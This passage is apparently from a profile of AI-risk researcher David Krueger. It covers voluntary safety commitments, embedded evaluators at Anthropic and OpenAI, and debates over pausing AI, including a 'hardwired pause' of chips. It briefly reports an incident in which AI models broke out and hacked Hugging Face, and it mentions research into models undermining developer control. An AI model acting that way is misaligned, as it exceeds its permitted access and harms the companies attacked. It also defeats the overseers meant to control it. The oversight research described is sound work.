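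### What companies do voluntarily

If-then commitments spread quickly. On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the paper, 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to state in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The final version of the paper came too late to have prompted this, and Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, before even the paper's first version. The companies set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, so the commitments lack the independent scrutiny that the paper called for.

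Safety cases are at an earlier stage. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic makes a similar kind of argument in its risk reports. METR (2026), the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk from models that automate AI research. Outside expert review of a developer's argument is part of what the 2024 paper asked for, but no regulator then decided whether Anthropic's argument was good enough.

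Auditor access has changed the most. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. In the OpenAI breakout that Krueger described to Democracy Now!, models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the breakout, because it arose much earlier in development. The incident suggests that the *Science* paper was right to ask for access from the start of development.

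Anthropic has come closest to granting it. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

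In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Under the 2024 *Science* paper's plan, a regulator could have examined the evidence without publishing it.

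OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

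Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than his promise.

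Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and can end them. Funding is also a problem, because Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there are still no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

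## How far did Krueger want to regulate and slow AI, and what were the objections?

At Cambridge, Krueger wanted governments to regulate frontier AI, and he thought the world had to be able to agree not to build some systems at all. He doesn't seem to have called publicly for a general pause until after he left. By September 2026 he wanted an immediate, indefinite and international pause, which governments would enforce by controlling AI chips. Most critics doubt that other countries would join, or worry about the power that enforcement would require.

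### What he asked for at Cambridge

Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone may want only more safety research, or binding rules that don't slow development. Krueger's later campaigning doesn't by itself show that he always wanted development to stop.

By January 2023, Krueger no longer thought research alone would be enough. "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved," he said in Trazzi's *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023). He expected researchers to keep improving, but thought they would not meet the very high standard needed to rule out extinction. He therefore thought people would need to be able to say "let's not pursue this development path", or to hold back particular systems for a time. This would take wide support in universities and beyond, he said, because the few already convinced could not do it alone.

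Krueger came closest to asking for a slowdown in those years when he said he wanted the world to be able to refuse AI systems. He didn't say which systems it should refuse, when, or who should decide.

It is unclear whether Krueger signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He is not among the best-known signatories, but he could be among the more than 30,000 people who eventually signed. He did not call for a pause in the title of any post he published on the forum LessWrong between November 2022 and September 2024. His own Statement on AI Risk left out policy.

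In his Future of Life Institute profile, Krueger wrote that "automated decision-making" seemed a clearer concept than "artificial intelligence", but that neither was precise enough to determine which systems needed which rules. In a November 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, he said there was "a window of opportunity" for international governance of how AI is developed. He argued for acting quickly because AI could become part of countries' geopolitical power and a matter of national security, and because rules would be harder to make once important parts of society depended on it.

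He did not call for a pause in that interview, but his government job limited his public outreach at the time, so he may have wanted more than he said. The strongest measure he publicly supported before leaving Cambridge was the 2024 *Science* paper's proposal that governments be ready to halt dangerous systems.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, also lists Krueger on its website, without a title or dates. The page describes him as a Cambridge professor and former research director at the AI Safety Institute, so it probably dates from 2024, after he left the institute and before he moved to Montreal. In April 2024 the group published a model bill that would have required permits for the riskiest AI systems and given a new federal agency emergency powers over them. Congress did not pass it. The bill fits what Krueger was saying about binding rules, but there is no sign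 that he helped write it.

### The argument for joint limits

Krueger had said something close to each step of his argument by the end of 2023, although he put the first two more bluntly in his later Canadian testimony:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Developers can give it goals only approximately, and Krueger told the committee that even a small error might lead it to take the resources people need to survive.
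2. Tests cannot show that such a system is safe.
3. Competition rewards developers who hurry.
4. Governments must therefore set limits that bind all developers at once.

Krueger differed from many colleagues on the third step. They worried that the world was spending too little on safety research. He told Trazzi that most of the risk came from trade-offs between safety and performance when companies develop and release their systems, and that these trade-offs would remain however much research anyone did.

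Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a new model for six more months. If both wait, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and its slower rival earns 1. If both rush, each earns 2. Each company earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 2. With a rule that makes both wait, each would earn 3.

These steps support some kind of limit but leave open how strict it should be. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a moderate version, in which developers stop when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, rest on an agreement between companies, use a shared auditor or be required by law. It would spare harmless models and cause little disruption if the danger never came. But it relies on tests to trigger the pause, and Krueger thinks tests will miss some dangers. Anyone who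 fully accepts his second step has a reason to prefer a pause that doesn't wait for a failed test.

AI companies dispute the first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that his company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, because he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

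### Would China go ahead anyway?

Krueger told the Canadian committee that the main American argument against stopping was that superintelligence is inevitable, because China will build it if the United States doesn't. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, whose department houses Krueger's old institute, made a similar argument against a pause in 2026. She said it would leave AI to be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage".

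The campaign group PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. It wants an international agreement that covers only the most powerful systems and lasts until there is a clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. That is a fair answer to Kendall, but it doesn't explain how to get China to join. When the heads of American AI companies proposed slowing down in September 2026, China called the plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

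Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a unilateral US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and weaker models and algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind and copying, but it would probably not hold them back for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. He also wants an international deal for that reason.

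Geoffrey Irving, the former AISI chief scientist who defended the institute's record, has come closer to Krueger on this point. In November 2026, Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* argued for one company stopping its frontier training first, moving its staff to alignment and product work, and resuming if no other company followed. If that happened, the company would have lost some time but not its business.

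Krueger (2026) answered the claim that AI is inevitable in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writing that AI "isn't a force of nature". It depends on a multi-trillion-dollar investment in some of the most sophisticated devices in existence, and people can decide not to make those devices. I think this refutes the literal claim that nobody could stop AI, but it doesn't show that governments will choose to.

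### Is a pause premature, or impossible to enforce?

The employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 did not ask for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz supported the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote that until recently he would have called a forced slowdown premature, partly because the tools for it were poor, but the Hugging Face attack made him less sure. Krueger answers that waiting for proof would take too long. He told the committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that an international agreement would take time.

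A pause could also make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* models a developer that pauses while computing power keeps growing. Its existing AI model still poses some danger during the pause, and the developer can catch up quickly afterwards. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers total risk, adding 0.028 during the pause but avoiding 0.201 later. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises total risk. These numbers depend heavily on the paper's assumptions, including that risk rises in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, the rush after a pause could do more harm. Still, the result gives some support to Krueger's urgency, since an earlier pause does more good.

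*Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as a forbidden training run needs chips equivalent to more than about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train AI. Someone who actively hides chips may be able to use more than that without being caught.

Counting chips also misses the ideas that let developers do more with fewer of them. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* points out, monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. Researchers in a secret data centre could therefore develop better algorithms and use them there. For this reason, *The Closing Window (2026)* proposes limiting research as well as banning large training runs and requiring big clusters of chips to be moved into monitored data centres. I find this the hardest practical problem for any long pause, because a paper or an idea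 is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

### Who would hold the power?

Enforcement on this scale worries people who fear governments more than they fear AI. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, answered that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

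Hodak's objection is exaggerated if inspectors watch only large data centres, which most people never enter. But some proposals go further. To catch forbidden research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses software that would scan everything people type into AI models and everything the models produce. *The Closing Window* adds that if dangerous systems already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. Hodak's objection therefore gets stronger the longer governments wait, which is a problem for anyone who opposes a pause on those grounds.

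Hodak was answering Hendrycks, but Krueger has faced the same objection. Mattila's interview with him has "Political Power Grab" in its title. Krueger wants governments to do most of the enforcement, above all those of the United States and China, which people worried about state power would dislike. He also warned the Canadian committee that even if companies keep control of superintelligent AI, political power will pass to systems that make decisions too quickly for people to take part. Kendall herself has said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, so leaving AI unregulated would concentrate power too.

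### From limits to a moratorium

The idea that people could lose power to AI systems they still nominally control became more important to Krueger after Cambridge. It was the subject of "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper he co-wrote in January 2025. If he is right, solving the control problem would not be enough, which helps explain why he now wants a moratorium with no end date.

He founded Evitable that year and was hiring by November. The nonprofit educates the public about AI's risks and wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", as Mattila reported. In his Canadian testimony, Krueger said one simple way to stop superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thought governments could do this because only a few companies can make the chips. He acknowledged that there might be cheaper methods, but thought this one was worth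 the cost if necessary.

By September 2026, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had supported him. Krueger called such appeals "very, very welcome" but said the plans were "not going far enough, fast enough", according to Vennavally-Rao's *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026).

### The hardwired pause

A month later, Krueger and a team of researchers proposed a less destructive way to use the chip supply, which they call a "hardwired pause". Today's AI chips can both train models and run finished ones. Governments would stop production of chips that can train models, phase out most or all of the existing ones, and replace them with chips that can only run approved models. Hospitals and businesses could go on using AI. A thief could not turn the new chips into a practical training cluster, because the restriction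 is built into the hardware.

The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, led the working group. In *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026) wrote that he had been sceptical of a pause and set out the report's case that one could last at least a decade, because governments could control several chokepoints in the supply chain and a new supply chain would be extraordinarily hard to build in secret. A cheater would also need a large share of the world's computing power for months or years to advance the frontier significantly.

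Krueger wrote that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If there are 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000 chips, far fewer than the report's estimate of hundreds of thousands or millions for a frontier run. But if secret research halved the number needed every year, a run that takes 500,000 chips today would take about 16,000 after five years, and the missing chips would be enough. The report's conclusion depends on there being no unforeseen breakthrough in methods, which is a strong assumption over a decade.

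The report also assumes that world leaders would rather pause than not, provided they could trust others to pause or catch them cheating. In the example of the two companies, rushing alone earned 4, more than waiting together, but for these leaders it is worth less than waiting together, say 2.5. They race only because they fear being left behind, so good inspections could be enough to stop them. This assumption sensibly separates the technical question from the political one, but it means the report cannot show that a pause will happen. Seven weeks later, Amodei still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

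The new chips would lessen the worry about surveillance, since inspectors would have less need to watch what each chip does. But someone would still have to decide which models to approve, and that would give them great power over what software the world could run.

### The politics in late 2026

Krueger wants governments to stop AI development now, which goes well beyond what the AI employees' letter requested. Its signatories, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, so that slowing down would be an option. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatures on 28 July, and it soon reached 1,224.

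In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill closer to Krueger's view. It would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Distrust is one obstacle to quick action. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

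Krueger argues that voters already want a pause. He pointed out that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November's elections went against the industry, and he expects the new Congress to debate how to pause AI rather than whether to. The ballot measures are weak evidence that voters want a pause, because people also oppose data centres over electricity bills and local building. Polls are better evidence. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Krueger also cites polls in which Americans favour a pause itself, but none shows how many would accept an indefinite one.
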